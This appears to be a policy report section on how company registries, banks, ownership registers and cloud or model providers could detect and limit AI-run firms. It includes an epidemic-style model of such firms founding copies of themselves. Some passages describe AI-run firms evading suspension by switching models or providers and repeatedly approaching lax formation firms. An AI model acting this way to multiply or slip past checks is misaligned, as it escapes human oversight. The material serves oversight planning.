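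While American regulators were writing rules for issuers, FinCEN withdrew a six-year-old plan for stricter recordkeeping in November 2026, Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan* reports. The plan would have required financial firms to record identifying details for smaller cross-border payments and extended the duty to cryptocurrency.

### Cloud and AI-model providers

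An AI-run firm also needs computers and a model, and it usually rents both, so cloud companies and AI developers are gatekeepers too. They do not have a bank's general KYC duties, and many accept a customer who supplies little more than an email address and a payment card, but they can suspend anyone who breaks their terms. Model providers normally receive an agent's instructions with its requests, so they, unlike banks and registries, could notice forty accounts sending almost identical instructions, a possible sign that one firm had copied itself. However, the accounts might belong to unrelated shops that bought the same software, and privacy commitments might prevent the provider from looking. A suspended firm could switch to another provider or run a downloadable model on rented machines, so suspension by one provider would stop it for good only if it could not adapt to another model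 or if other providers also refused it.

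## Beneficial-ownership rules: tracing a firm to a person

A list of shareholders may not show police who profited from a fraud, because the only shareholder may be another company. The Council of Europe's *Transparency and beneficial ownership* explains that criminals can use complex company structures to hide assets, and that the concept of the beneficial owner, the human being who ultimately owns or controls a company, developed in response.

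Banks ask for beneficial owners' names when a company opens an account, but each bank sees only its own customers. A national register could show every company with the same beneficial owner, whichever banks the companies use. That would help anyone trying to count AI-run firms, since copies of one shop might trade under different names in different states and still belong to one person.

### How the law defines an owner

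The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), whose standards against money laundering most countries follow, requires a beneficial owner to be a natural person (a human being). A parent company or an AI agent therefore cannot be one. A company can have more than one beneficial owner, according to Tax Justice Network's *Glossary Proposals to reform Recommendation 25* (2022), which sets out the FATF's wording alongside the campaign group's suggested changes.

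The FATF's standards describe a search in up to three steps:

1. Look for every human who holds a large enough share of the company, directly or through other companies. Countries choose the threshold, which can be no higher than 25 per cent.
2. If there is nobody, or if the large shareholders do not seem to be in charge, look for a human who controls the company in some other way, such as a right to appoint most of its directors.
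3. If there is still nobody, record a human who holds a senior management post, such as the chief executive.

National rules vary this pattern:

| Rules | Share threshold | Control test | If nobody meets either test |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Corporate Transparency Act, as first applied | 25% or more | "Substantial control", which senior officers have automatically | Rarely arises, because most companies have a senior officer |
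| UK register of people with significant control | More than 25% of shares or votes | A right to appoint or remove most of the board, or other "significant influence or control" | The company states that it has no such person |
| EU regulation, from July 2027 | 25% or more | Control through votes, appointment rights or other means | The company names its senior managers |

If four friends each own exactly a quarter of a company, all four are beneficial owners under the American and EU thresholds, but their shares alone would not make any of them beneficial owners in Britain.

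### A chain of three companies

Suppose a company called Shop runs a gift shop. Another company, Middle, owns 80 per cent of Shop, and the shop's manager, Cara, owns the other 20 per cent. A third company, Top, owns 70 per cent of Middle, and Dev owns the other 30 per cent. Ana owns 60 per cent of Top and Ben owns 40 per cent.

To find each person's share of Shop, multiply the percentages along the chain:

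| Person | Direct holding | Calculation | Share of Shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60% of Top | 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 | 33.6% |
| Dev | 30% of Middle | 0.3 × 0.8 | 24% |
| Ben | 40% of Top | 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.8 | 22.4% |
| Cara | 20% of Shop | 0.2 | 20% |

Only Ana passes a 25 per cent threshold, so Shop must name her. She also controls Shop, because she can outvote Ben at Top, Top can outvote Dev at Middle, and Middle can outvote Cara at Shop. Under the American Act as first applied, Shop would also have had to name Cara if she was its chief executive. Under the FATF's three steps, Cara's job matters only if the search for an owner fails.

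Multiplying ownership shares can understate a person's power over a firm. If Ana owned 51 per cent of Top, Top owned 51 per cent of Middle and Middle owned 51 per cent of Shop, her share of Shop would be only about 13 per cent, yet she could outvote the other owners at every level. She would have to be identified through the control test.

British law treats a person with a majority stake in a company as holding everything that company holds, rather than multiplying the stakes along the chain, so Ana would count as holding Middle's 51 per cent of Shop. If all three companies were British, though, Shop's entry would name Middle, Middle's would name Top, and only Top's would name Ana. If Middle and Top were ordinary Delaware companies, Shop would have to name Ana in its own entry.

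### An AI-run firm with a passive owner

Now suppose that Ana owns all of Top, Top owns all of Middle, Middle owns all of Shop, and an AI agent manages the shop. Ana supplied the money and reads a one-page summary every three months, but she has never overruled the agent. Her share is 1 × 1 × 1, or 100 per cent, and she also has control because she can replace the agent. Shop would name only Ana as its beneficial owner, and it would file the same information if she ran the shop herself.

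Ana's agent would meet the control tests if it were a person. The original American reporting rule covered individuals who direct a company's important decisions or have substantial influence over them. British government guidance gives the example of a person whose recommendations are always, or almost always, followed by shareholders with most of the votes. Because the agent isn't a person, a company that applied the tests correctly would leave it out.

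Naming Ana is still useful because tax inspectors then know whose income to examine, investigators know whom to question, and a court can order her to switch the agent off. However, being named in a register doesn't make her liable for the shop's debts, and she may be unable to explain why the agent ordered something or dismissed someone.

The register also wouldn't show changes in who runs the firm. Ana could hand a shop she had managed for ten years to an AI agent, or replace one agent with another, and have nothing to report.

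The FATF's standards may give governments a way to identify AI-run firms. According to the FSRC, the financial regulator of St Kitts and Nevis, ownership information must now be "adequate", meaning it identifies the owners and the means through which they exercise ownership or control. Ana's truthful answer would be that she holds all the shares and lets software run the shop. Firms usually have to give registers only a category, such as shares or votes, but a government could add a question about management or require AI-run firms to say so publicly.

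### Ownership across generations of firms

If an AI-run firm founds wholly owned subsidiaries, the ownership rules trace them all to the same person. Selling shares in the subsidiaries weakens that link, because the person's stake shrinks with each generation. Suppose Ana owns 70 per cent of an AI-run shop, the shop founds another and keeps 70 per cent of it, and each new shop does the same. Ana's share is 70 per cent of the first shop, 49 per cent of the second, 34.3 per cent of the third and about 24 per cent of the fourth.

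From the fourth shop onwards, Ana's stake would fall below a 25 per cent threshold even if she weren't trying to hide. The control test should still identify her, because there is a majority shareholder at each level. But someone would have to trace four companies to apply that test, whereas applying a share threshold takes only arithmetic.

A shop founded with copied instructions and strangers' money would have no ownership link to its parent. The register would correctly name the strangers as its beneficial owners but would not show that the two shops were related.

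### Owners that lead back to other companies

A chain of ownership may also form a circle that never reaches a person, as when Shop owns Top, Top owns Middle and Middle owns Shop. Bayern's proposal for two LLCs that are each other's only members has the same structure. British law generally prevents such circles, because a subsidiary cannot be a shareholder in its parent.

If an AI agent makes all the decisions, nobody meets the control test either. Under the FATF's third step, the company would then name a senior manager. That could be a human director hired to sign papers, who has no stake in the firm and makes none of its decisions. Investigators could question the director, but the director might not be able to change what the firm did.

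Chains are probably more likely to end at a foreign company whose owners are secret. If Middle owns all of Shop and an overseas company owns all of Middle, the calculation is 1 × 1 × an unknown share. Shop can ask the overseas company for its owners' names, but it may get no answer. Shop might then be tempted to list its own director and stop looking, which is why the FATF treats naming a senior manager as a last resort.

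### The international standard and the European registers

According to FATF's *Guidance on Beneficial Ownership of Legal Persons* (2023), countries agreed in March 2022 to tighten the FATF's Recommendation 24, which covers companies and other legal entities. Authorities must have access to adequate, accurate and up-to-date information about companies' true owners, through a public body or an equally efficient mechanism. The guidance favours combining sources, such as companies' own records and a public register, because FATF evaluations found that countries that did so were better at preventing misuse. Recommendation 24 is not a treaty, so the FATF enforces it through evaluations and its public list.

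Britain has had a register of people with significant control since 2016. Anyone can search it online for free. An entry gives the person's name, nationality, and month and year of birth, and it describes their stake in bands, such as more than 25 but not more than 50 per cent. The people listed must now verify their identity. A reader could use the register to find one person behind forty companies, provided the entries were accurate and the reader followed each chain of ownership to its end.

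Since 2022 Britain has had another register, for foreign companies that own land there or hold long leases on it. These companies must identify their beneficial owners, or their managers if they can't identify any. A three-year lease like Andon Market's is too short to be covered.

European Union countries also built registers of owners, and a 2018 directive required them to let anyone see basic details. On 22 November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck that requirement down. In one of the cases, a property company had asked Luxembourg's registry to restrict access to its owner's details, arguing that publication exposed the owner to fraud, kidnapping and blackmail. The court ruled that public access seriously interfered with the rights to private life and data protection, and went beyond what was strictly necessary to fight money laundering. Luxembourg and the Netherlands closed their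 registers to the public within days.

Police, tax authorities and other public bodies kept their access. A 2024 directive also gives access to people with a "legitimate interest", which journalists and campaign groups working on financial crime are presumed to have. Any office set up to monitor AI-run firms would need a similar right of access, because the court's reasoning makes the registers unlikely to reopen fully.

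An EU regulation due to apply from 10 July 2027 will replace differing national definitions of a beneficial owner with a single one. To calculate a person's stake, companies will have to multiply the shares along each ownership chain and, if there is more than one chain, add the results. The European Commission can set a lower ownership threshold for riskier types of company. Some foreign companies will also have to register their beneficial owners, for example when they buy property in the EU. The regulation's definition of a beneficial owner does not depend on whether a human or software manages the company.

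### The American register

The Corporate Transparency Act, which became law on 1 January 2021, required FinCEN to build a database of companies' owners. FinCEN began collecting reports in January 2024. Only law enforcement and certain other authorised users could search the database.

*Corporate Transparency* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, notes that ownership reports have an advantage over bank checks because a report filed when a company is formed can reveal its original owners. Companies also had to report a change of owner within 30 days.

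The Act exempted 23 categories of organisation, most of which already gave similar information to regulators. One exemption covered large operating companies, defined as those with more than 20 full-time employees in the United States, more than $5 million in annual American sales and an office in the country. An AI-run company with $50 million in sales and three employees would have had to report its owners, while a competitor with the same sales and 25 employees would not. The staffing requirement, which Congress did not write with AI in mind, would have kept many AI-run firms in the database.

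#### How the rule shrank

Opponents challenged the Act in court as reporting began. Federal courts in two cases blocked the reporting requirements nationwide in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies*. The requirements came back into force on 18 February 2025, but on 2 March the Treasury said it would no longer enforce them against US citizens or domestic companies.

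Later that month, FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025) put the change into an interim rule, which exempted every company formed in the United States. A final rule made the exemption permanent on 14 August 2026. Foreign companies registered to do business in a state must still report their foreign owners, but they need not name any US persons who own them, so a foreign company with only American owners files a report that lists no owners.

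Whether a company must report its owner now depends more on where it was formed than on who owns it. If a Canadian forms an AI-run company in Canada and registers it to trade in New York, the company must report that person as its owner, but a Delaware LLC formed by the same person to run the same business does not have to report anyone.

Bisanz and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 companies must still report, while Randall (2026), in *FinCEN rule "essentially dead" for U.S. firms, compliance experts warn*, cites a FinCEN estimate of about 28,000. Both figures are less than 0.1 per cent of the 32.6 million companies that the original rule covered.

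States have not filled the gap. According to Debevoise's *FinCEN Finalizes Narrowed Beneficial Ownership Reporting Regime* (2026), New York is the only state with its own ownership-reporting law, and it currently applies the law only to LLCs formed abroad. Most states ask for some names, such as directors or LLC managers, but GAO notes that these people may not own the firm.

#### Deleting the reports

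FinCEN also plans to delete the information it has already collected about American companies and individuals. Companies formed in the United States had filed about 15 million reports by March 2025. FinCEN expects to delete the information all at once, using evidence such as a US passport or driving licence to decide whose to remove. It will not delete anything filed after 10 February 2027.

According to Pycraft (2026), in *FATF US evaluation 2026*, FinCEN asked the National Archives for authority to dispose of the reports, and the public could comment until 30 November. Pycraft had found no decision by 1 December. Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* says it is unclear whether deletion has begun.

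### The case for the rollback

Critics argue that the Act burdened millions of honest firms to catch a small number of criminals. West Virginia Press Association's *Attorney General McCuskey leads multistate coalition to protect small businesses* cites FinCEN's estimate that small businesses would spend more than 150 million hours and nearly $30 billion on compliance in the first two years. That averages about four and a half hours and $920 for each of the 32.6 million businesses. A baker with one shop and a simple ownership structure would probably have spent less, but might still have worried about the heavy penalties for not filing.

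The Treasury now accepts this criticism of its earlier rule. Venable's *FinCEN Finalizes a "Permanent" Corporate Transparency Act Rule* (2026) quotes the department's admission that it had been "inadequately appreciative of business burden". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in the department's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) that the change would not compromise national security. The department argues that foreign criminals pose the greater risk, and that the remaining reports therefore cover the people who matter most.

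Privacy is the main argument for deleting the old reports. Someone who stole the database would have identifying details for the owners of millions of small companies, most of whom are no longer required to supply them. The European court accepted a similar concern about owners' safety, although its ruling was about public access and did not restrict police access.

Opponents also challenge the Act on constitutional grounds. According to the West Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General McCuskey leads multistate coalition to protect small businesses*, the coalition wants to restore states' rights over the regulation of companies. But a federal appeals court ruled in December 2025 that Congress had the power to pass the Act, and Law360's *Justices Won't Hear Corporate Transparency Act Challenges* reports that in October 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear two challenges to it. A later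 administration could therefore bring reporting back without a new law.

AI may weaken the argument that ownership reporting is too burdensome. An agent that can form an LLC and prepare its bank application could also fill in an ownership report, leaving the owner to check the names. Reporting would then be easier for both a baker and someone with fifty AI-run companies, so the reports would be more useful as a record than as a deterrent.

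### The case against it

Critics reply that American criminals use American shell companies, which have no real business of their own. GAO cites cases from the Treasury's 2026 risk assessment in which people used shell companies to launder money from drug trafficking, cybercrime and fraud. GAO recommended that the Treasury identify ways to fill the gap in ownership information, but the Treasury disagreed. Nelson Bunn of the National District Attorneys Association says in FACT Coalition's *Criminals Get Free Pass in Treasury’s Rule Rolling Back Protections* that the exemption makes it harder for prosecutors to tell criminals from legitimate businesses.

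On 27 October 2026 the attorneys general of 20 states and the District of Columbia sued to overturn the rule. They argue that the Treasury may exempt particular kinds of company but cannot repeal an Act of Congress by exempting nearly all of them. The Act requires FinCEN to keep each report for at least five years after a company terminates, and the states say an exempted company has not terminated. *Attorney General Raoul Leads Lawsuit Against Trump Administration Rule* (Illinois Attorney General, 2026) adds that the reports might contain evidence of unsolved crimes. Delaware joined the lawsuit, although its registry does not ask who owns a new LLC.

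The burden argument justifies simplifying the form better than it justifies exempting almost everyone. It also does little to support deleting the reports already filed, because companies have already paid the cost of filing them. The final rule issued in August added little for businesses. GAO's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision* (2026) puts its extra first-year savings at about $233,000, which excludes the much larger savings from the 2025 interim rule.

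Nobody checked the information companies submitted to the database, according to the FATF's evaluation of the United States, published on 1 December 2026. A dishonest owner could have named someone else, so the reports were leads for investigators, not proof of ownership.

The evaluators still thought the country was worse off without the domestic reports. PYMNTS's *Global Watchdog FATF Presses US on Corporate Transparency Gaps* (2026) summarises their view that gaps in corporate transparency are a vulnerability in an otherwise mature and highly capable system. They rated American ownership transparency "Low", as in 2016, and found the country only partially compliant with Recommendation 24. According to the FACT Coalition, which campaigns for financial transparency, the FATF had raised the Recommendation 24 rating to "largely compliant" in 2024 because of the Act.

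The FATF also criticised the light regulation of lawyers, accountants and businesses that form companies for customers. Such businesses could have been another source of information, since they may deal with the same founder many times. Pycraft explains that the United States now has three years to make a list of improvements, including ending the exemption for US persons. The country is still not on the FATF's list of countries under increased monitoring.

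For oversight of AI-run firms, the main loss is a way to count how many American companies one person owns. Even the original Act set no limit on that number and did not require companies to report who managed them. But it would have revealed a purchase like the one Skyfall AI plans, because the purchased company would have had to report its new owner.

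## What tests and statistics show about the checks

The FATF evaluates countries through questionnaires, visits and discussions, but it does not test how individual firms treat customers. Three political scientists, Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman, have run two such tests, in which they asked thousands of company-formation firms and banks for their services and recorded the answers. Britain's registry also publishes statistics on how many companies people formed before and after it began to check identities.

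### Emails to company-formation firms

Many founders, especially foreign ones, pay a formation firm to deal with the registry, and FATF standards expect these firms to identify their customers. In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether they do by sending 7,466 emails, under the names of 21 invented consultants, to 3,773 formation and law firms in 182 countries. Nearly half of the firms were American.

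Every consultant wanted a company that would reduce his taxes, limit his liability and keep his affairs confidential. He asked what it would cost and which identity documents the firm required. The researchers randomly varied the rest of the email, so that any consistent difference in the replies would come from the wording. In the baseline version, the consultant lived in a rich country with little corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand. In a "corruption" version, he came from a country such as Uzbekistan and worked in government procurement. In a "terrorism" version, he was, for example, a Lebanese citizen in Saudi Arabia who advised Muslim charities. In other versions he offered extra money for confidentiality, mentioned the FATF's identification rule or warned of penalties.

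The breakdown in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) implies that about a quarter of replies asked for a certified copy of a photo identity document, such as a passport. Only these replies counted as fully compliant. About another quarter accepted uncertified documents, 22 per cent asked for no documents, and the rest refused the business.

The next table covers the firms outside the United States, plus 63 American ones. Each row shows what happened to every 100 emails of that type:

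| Email | No documents required | Uncertified documents | Certified documents | Refused | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8.7 | 16.5 | 18.9 | 11.1 | 44.9 |
| Corruption risk | 8.9 | 14.0 | 15.2 | 8.4 | 53.6 |
| Terrorism risk | 5.4 | 11.1 | 15.3 | 10.1 | 58.1 |
| Extra payment offered | 6.0 | 17.6 | 14.2 | 12.3 | 49.9 |
| FATF rule mentioned | 9.0 | 16.4 | 16.9 | 9.2 | 48.6 |

The consultant who looked corrupt was as likely as the baseline consultant to get a company without showing any documents, and less likely to have to show certified ones. FATF standards, by contrast, call for closer checks on riskier customers. Firms were more cautious about the possible terrorist, but mostly by not replying to him.

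Telling firms about the FATF's rule made no significant difference, so ignorance alone does not explain the results. But when emails to American firms mentioned the IRS, which can punish them, the share that led to an offer without documents fell from 11.1 to 7.6 per cent.

A firm that doesn't reply to a suspicious customer may be screening him out. To test this, the researchers sent the firms that hadn't replied a harmless email asking only whether they were still in business and taking customers. More than 90 per cent ignored that too, so most had probably not been screening anyone.

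### Strict and lax countries

Findley and colleagues also calculated that, to get an offer that required no documents, a customer would have to approach on average about 25 firms in tax havens, 12 in developing countries and 8 in the rich countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

In eight countries, no firm the researchers approached offered a company without requiring documents. Those countries included the Cayman Islands and the United Arab Emirates, home to the two places LoPucki ranked as most hospitable to algorithmic entities. The two results are compatible, because LoPucki judged what the law allows a company to be, while the emails tested whether anyone asked who was behind it.

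Formation firms in the United States were lax about documents. About a quarter of the American firms' inboxes produced a reply, but the firms required no documents in 41.5 per cent of those replies, compared with 16.5 per cent in the international sample. They asked for certified documents in only ten of the 660 American replies. The United States did not license formation firms, while several countries that did had nearly perfect records.

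The peer-reviewed paper *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) analysed 1,639 of the firms, in 176 countries. In tax havens, 40 per cent of baseline emails led to a request for certified documents, compared with 14 per cent in OECD countries. Firms in developing countries were less likely than those in OECD countries to ask for nothing, but among firms that replied, a slightly larger share of those in developing countries fell short of the full standard.

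The same article compared firms' behaviour with their countries' FATF grades. The grade for ownership transparency explained less than 4 per cent of the variation in behaviour, and the grades for customer checks explained almost none. A government could therefore learn little from the laws already in force about whether using registries or formation firms to limit AI-run firms would work.

### The second round, ten years later

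The researchers repeated the exercise in 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 emails. In the meantime several countries had opened registers of beneficial owners, and the FATF had revised its standards. Findley and colleagues found no improvement:

| Outcome, per 100 emails | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| No documents required | 8.7 | 10.0 |
| Uncertified documents | 10.2 | 9.1 |
| Certified documents | 9.7 | 5.6 |
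| Refused | 10.5 | 14.5 |
| No reply | 60.5 | 61.9 |

The two rounds used different lists of firms, so the small rise in offers without documents may not reflect a real change. The rise in refusals is larger. The share of emails that led to any offer (the sum of the first three rows) fell from 28.6 to 24.7 per cent. Formation firms had apparently become harder to use for customers in general, but not for those who wanted to stay anonymous.

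The new ownership registers may have had little effect because they did not require proof of who the owners were. Companies House, for instance, could not yet challenge filings that named invented owners.

### Emails to banks

For their next experiment, the researchers legally formed a dozen companies and asked all the world's internationally connected banks for accounts in the companies' names (Findley, Nielson and Sharman 2024, *Banking bad?*). The companies were registered in different places to signal different risks. The Australian and New Zealand companies served as the low-risk baseline, while others were registered in tax havens, in countries with a reputation for corruption, and in Pakistan, which was meant to signal a risk of terrorist financing. Some emails also said that the owner wanted to remain secret, and the stated turnover ranged from $500,000 to $30 million.

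*Behavioral Institutionalism*, an earlier draft by Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2021), reports that banks answered 3,532 of 15,563 emails, or 22.7 per cent. The researchers had asked 116 scholars to predict the results, and the scholars expected banks to react strongly to risk. The actual differences in response were small, and a sixtyfold difference in turnover had no significant effect.

Banks reacted most to the Pakistani companies and to requests for secrecy. They refused or ignored more of these applicants but did not ask a larger share of them for identity documents. The researchers suggest that bank staff follow the same standard procedures for every applicant. Such procedures can handle a passport or a banned country but are poorly suited to weighing several warning signs together.

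*Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021), an account by the investigative journalism network ICIJ, reports that about a third of the replies that asked for identity documents did not say the documents had to be the owner's. A representative's passport, such as a nominee's, would apparently have been enough, at least at that stage.

These emails tested only the first contact. A bank that seemed relaxed by email might have asked harder questions before opening an account, and the study did not test how well banks monitor payments afterwards.

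### Britain before and after identity checks

New British directors have had to verify their identity since 18 November 2025. The rule applied to the whole country at once, which leaves no unaffected group to compare them with. A comparison with the same quarter a year earlier at least allows for seasonal changes, such as the usual lull around Christmas:

| Quarter | New companies | A year earlier | Change |
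|---|---|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | 209,798 | 217,815 | −3.7% |
| October to December 2025 | 184,888 | 181,261 | +2.0% |
| January to March 2026 | 204,612 | 211,112 | −3.1% |
| April to June 2026 | 192,287 | 209,798 | −8.3% |

The first row, from Companies House's *Incorporated companies in the UK April to June 2025* (2025), shows that registrations were already falling before the checks became compulsory. The rise in the second row, from Companies House's *Incorporated companies in the UK October to December 2025* (2026), is surprising because the checks were compulsory for almost half of that quarter.

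Weekly figures suggested a much larger effect. Mobunti's *17th to 23rd Nov 2025 Company Formation Statistics* (2025) counts 10,236 new companies in the week the checks began, 30 per cent below the average week. Sumsub's *UK Company Registrations Fall Sharply After New Anti-Fraud Rules Take Effect* (2025) still reported a fall of about 30 per cent on 29 December. Sumsub sells identity checks, so it has an interest in the result. Briefly's *Anti-fraud crackdown triggers sharp fall in new company registrations*, a digest of a press report, quotes a commentator who took the fall as a sign of how many sham companies had been registering.

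A lasting fall of 30 per cent does not fit the official totals. The checks applied to 44 of the quarter's 92 days, so a fall of that size would have cut the quarter's registrations by about 14 per cent. Some founders probably hurried to register before the deadline, since Mobunti's count for the previous week was 13 per cent above average. Others may have waited while they worked out how to verify themselves. Comparing December with an average week also exaggerates the fall, as it would in any year.

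By January to March 2026 the yearly fall was 3.1 per cent, about the same as before the checks, according to Companies House's *Incorporated companies in the UK January to March 2026* (2026). On its own, that would suggest a brief disruption. It would not show that sham founders had gone away, because some could have returned with a nominee willing to be verified.

The recovery did not last, however. Companies House's *Incorporated companies in the UK* (2026), which covers April to June, implies a yearly fall of 8.3 per cent, or 17,511 companies. Several other changes could have contributed:

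- The rise in the online application fee took effect on 1 February 2026. The January to March figures include two months at the higher price, but some founders may have registered in January to avoid it.
- Landlords formed fewer companies. Young (2026), in *Buy-to-let company formations head for first fall since 2008*, reports 41,483 in the first eight months of 2026, down from 44,802. At that rate, landlords would explain only about a tenth of the total fall in the first half of the year.
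- Companies House changed its counting method with the April to June release. The change seems too small to matter here, because the new method's starting total for April is only seven companies lower than the old method's total for the end of March.
- The registry's online services were down from 12 to 16 June. Yet founders still formed more companies in June than in May.

The data company Beauhurst did its own count, and its *New Startup Index H1 2026* puts the fall in registrations for the first half of the year at 5.7 per cent, which matches the official figures. The identity checks could have caused most of that fall or very little of it, because registrations were already declining and the fee rise took effect within three months of the checks. A permanent fall of 30 per cent, though, looks very unlikely.

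The test is also incomplete because existing directors had a 12-month transition period, as Companies House (2025) explained before the launch. The effect on companies already registered will therefore appear only in later figures. Knights' *Delayed* reports that the registry postponed compulsory checks on people who file documents until at least November 2026.

### What happens when registration gets easier

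Simeon Djankov and three colleagues, in *The Regulation of Entry* (2002), counted the official steps needed to start a business in 85 countries. The number ranged from 2 in Canada to 21 in the Dominican Republic. Countries with more steps tended to have more corruption and larger unofficial economies, but not better products or cleaner environments. This correlation doesn't show that longer procedures cause corruption, since corrupt officials may add steps to collect bribes, but it weakens the assumption that longer procedures keep out bad firms.

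Portugal provides a better test because its reform reached different places at different times, so researchers could compare places that had it with places still waiting. From 2005, one-stop offices called *Empresa na Hora* ("business on the spot") let founders form a company in about an hour instead of several weeks. In *Do Entry Regulations Deter Entrepreneurship and Job Creation?* (2014), Lee Branstetter and colleagues found that the reform led people to start more firms and create more jobs. The additional firms were mostly small, in trades such as farming, construction and retail, and their owners had less education than earlier founders. These firms were also less likely to survive their first two years.

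Mexico introduced a similar scheme city by city. Studies by Miriam Bruhn and by David Kaplan and colleagues each estimated that registrations rose by about 5 per cent. Kaplan's team found that most of the increase was temporary.

These results suggest that paperwork mainly deters founders who were barely willing to start, and that many of the firms it prevents would soon have closed. A short-lived firm has less time to found another, so easier registration could add many AI-run firms without increasing their reproduction as much. But the extra Portuguese firms were fragile partly because of who founded them and which trades they were in, and an AI-run firm that copied a tested business might last longer.

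When an AI agent fills in the forms, a ten-step procedure may take its owner a few minutes, while a baker without an agent still loses several days. Adding steps would then slow human founders more than AI-run firms. A fee would cost both the same, and requiring a human to appear in person would take time from both.

### Costs to ordinary founders

The formation-firm experiment gives a rough measure of how checks treat honest applicants. Formation firms made an offer, with or without asking for documents, in response to 44 per cent of baseline emails, 38 per cent of the corruption version and 32 per cent of the terrorism version. Most real consultants from Uzbekistan are not corrupt, and most people who work with Muslim charities do not finance terrorists, so checks that react to such signals put much of their burden on innocent people.

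Banks can be hard to reach even when nothing looks suspicious. Before the bank experiment, the researchers emailed every bank in the sample to ask whether it served international customers and could later let a company take card payments. About 75 per cent did not answer. The researchers then telephoned 95 of these banks and got through to fewer than a quarter. A founder abroad might give up after a few attempts, but an AI agent could keep trying at almost no cost.

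Banks can close a firm's account after opening it. In 2024, eight British banks told the House of Commons Treasury Committee that they had closed more than 140,000 business accounts in a year, about 2.7 per cent of the total. They had many reasons, and the figure does not show how many of the owners had done anything wrong.

Even an accurate check can stop more honest founders than dishonest ones when dishonest founders are rare. If 1,000 people apply to form companies and 20 of them are dishonest, a check that stops 80 per cent of the dishonest applicants and wrongly stops 5 per cent of the honest ones turns away 16 dishonest people and 49 honest ones. Rules aimed at AI-run firms would face the same problem while such firms remained a small share of applicants.

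Official statistics cannot show how serious this is in Britain, because the number of new companies falls both when the identity check deters fraudsters and when honest founders give up on it.

### Applying the results to AI-run firms

None of these studies or statistics measures AI-run firms. The researchers wrote their emails before any business like Andon Market existed, and no registry asks whether software manages a company.

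A count of "AI" companies does not show how many firms are run by AI. Ingham (2026), in *3,183 'AI' companies registered in UK in first nine months of 2026*, reports a 29 per cent rise in such registrations, based on an analysis by the law firm LegalVision. The count seems to depend largely on company names, so it could include an AI consultancy staffed entirely by humans and miss a gift shop with an AI manager. The 3,183 companies were about 0.5 per cent of all British registrations in the period.

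The evidence still helps in judging what checks could do. Most of it concerns whether gatekeepers ask for the owner's identity, which an AI-run firm with a cooperative human owner can give truthfully. Even the strict formation firms of the Cayman Islands would be no obstacle to such a firm.

The results matter more for an AI-run firm with no owner to name. In the international sample, 8.4 per cent of emails led to an offer that required no documents. If each approach independently had that chance, 30 approaches would have about a 93 per cent chance of producing at least one such offer. An agent could send 30 emails with less effort than a person, and lax gatekeepers matter more when applicants are persistent. After formation, the company would still need a bank account and a responsible party for its tax number.

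If, as in the bank study, banks barely distinguish between customers on risks that regulators have for years told them to watch, an instruction to be careful with AI-run firms would probably achieve little. A rule that can be applied by following a script, such as a fixed limit on how many companies one verified person may own, has a better chance of working.

Until a new company law took effect in July 2024, China let a person form only one single-owner limited company, and that company could not form another single-owner company. The rule would have stopped an AI-run firm with one owner from founding a wholly owned copy of itself, but not from founding a copy with a second shareholder.

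## When checks would shrink a population of AI-run firms

A fixed rule such as China's blocks only some foundings, so whether AI-run firms still multiply depends on how many foundings succeed. Epidemiologists have the same problem with quarantines and vaccines, which rarely prevent every infection. They use the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of people one case infects. For firms, R is the average number of new firms one firm founds in its lifetime.

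*Evolution and emergence of novel human infections* (Arinaminpathy and McLean, 2009) explains that a new infection can establish itself only if R, the average number of people each case infects, is above 1, and that outbreaks with R below 1 always die out. The same arithmetic can show how strict gatekeepers would have to be to shrink a population of AI-run firms, and which loopholes would matter most.

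### From pass rates to R

If an AI-run firm tries to found *n* other firms during its life, each attempt needs a registry to accept the filing, a person to act as registrant, a bank to open an account and a payment provider to accept the business. If these four outcomes are independent, R, the average number of firms it succeeds in founding, is *n* multiplied by the four pass rates.

Every number in this model is illustrative. The email tests of banks and formation firms recorded first replies, not completed foundings, and nobody has counted how often AI-run firms try to found others. Andon Market has not tried, so its R is 0 so far regardless of the gatekeepers.

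Let *n* be 10, and let the pass rates be 0.9 at the registry, 0.5 for the registrant, 0.6 at the bank and 0.8 at the payment provider:

R = 10 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 2.16

Ten such firms would found about 22 in the next generation, those would found about 47, and the sixth generation would have just over 1,000. If banks cut their pass rate to 0.15, R would fall to 0.54, and the generations after the first ten firms would number about five, then three, then one or two.

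Banks could be less strict than that and still shrink the population. *Structure of epidemic models* (Kuniya, 2021) gives the share of infections that a control measure must prevent as 1 − 1/R, which is 54 per cent when R is 2.16. Banks could achieve this alone by cutting their pass rate from 0.6 to just under 0.28, or all four gatekeepers could each turn away 18 per cent of the applicants they now accept. If the extra refusals fell on everyone equally, either method would also stop more than half of the human founders who now get through, which is a reason to look for checks that affect the two groups differently.

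The number of attempts matters as much as the pass rates. With the bank pass rate at 0.15, about one attempt in 19 succeeds, so a firm that made 19 attempts in its life instead of 10 would bring R back above 1. AI agents lower the cost of each attempt, and a fee or minimum deposit for each new company would raise that cost again.

R also leaves out time. *Microbial Primer* notes that it indicates how fast an epidemic might grow only when combined with the time between one case and the next. Growth from ten firms to 1,000 in six generations would take six months if each generation lasted a month, and 18 years if each lasted three years. A six-week wait for a bank account would slow the growth, but would not reverse it unless the wait led firms to make fewer attempts to start new ones.

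A line of firms can also die out by chance when R is above 1. In Arinaminpathy and McLean's account, the probability of this is 1/R for a line that starts with one case and (1/R)ⁿ for one that starts with n cases. With R at 2.16, a single firm's line would have a 46 per cent chance of dying out, but five firms would have only a 2 per cent chance that all their lines would die out. Chance is therefore more likely to help gatekeepers who act while there are only a few such firms.

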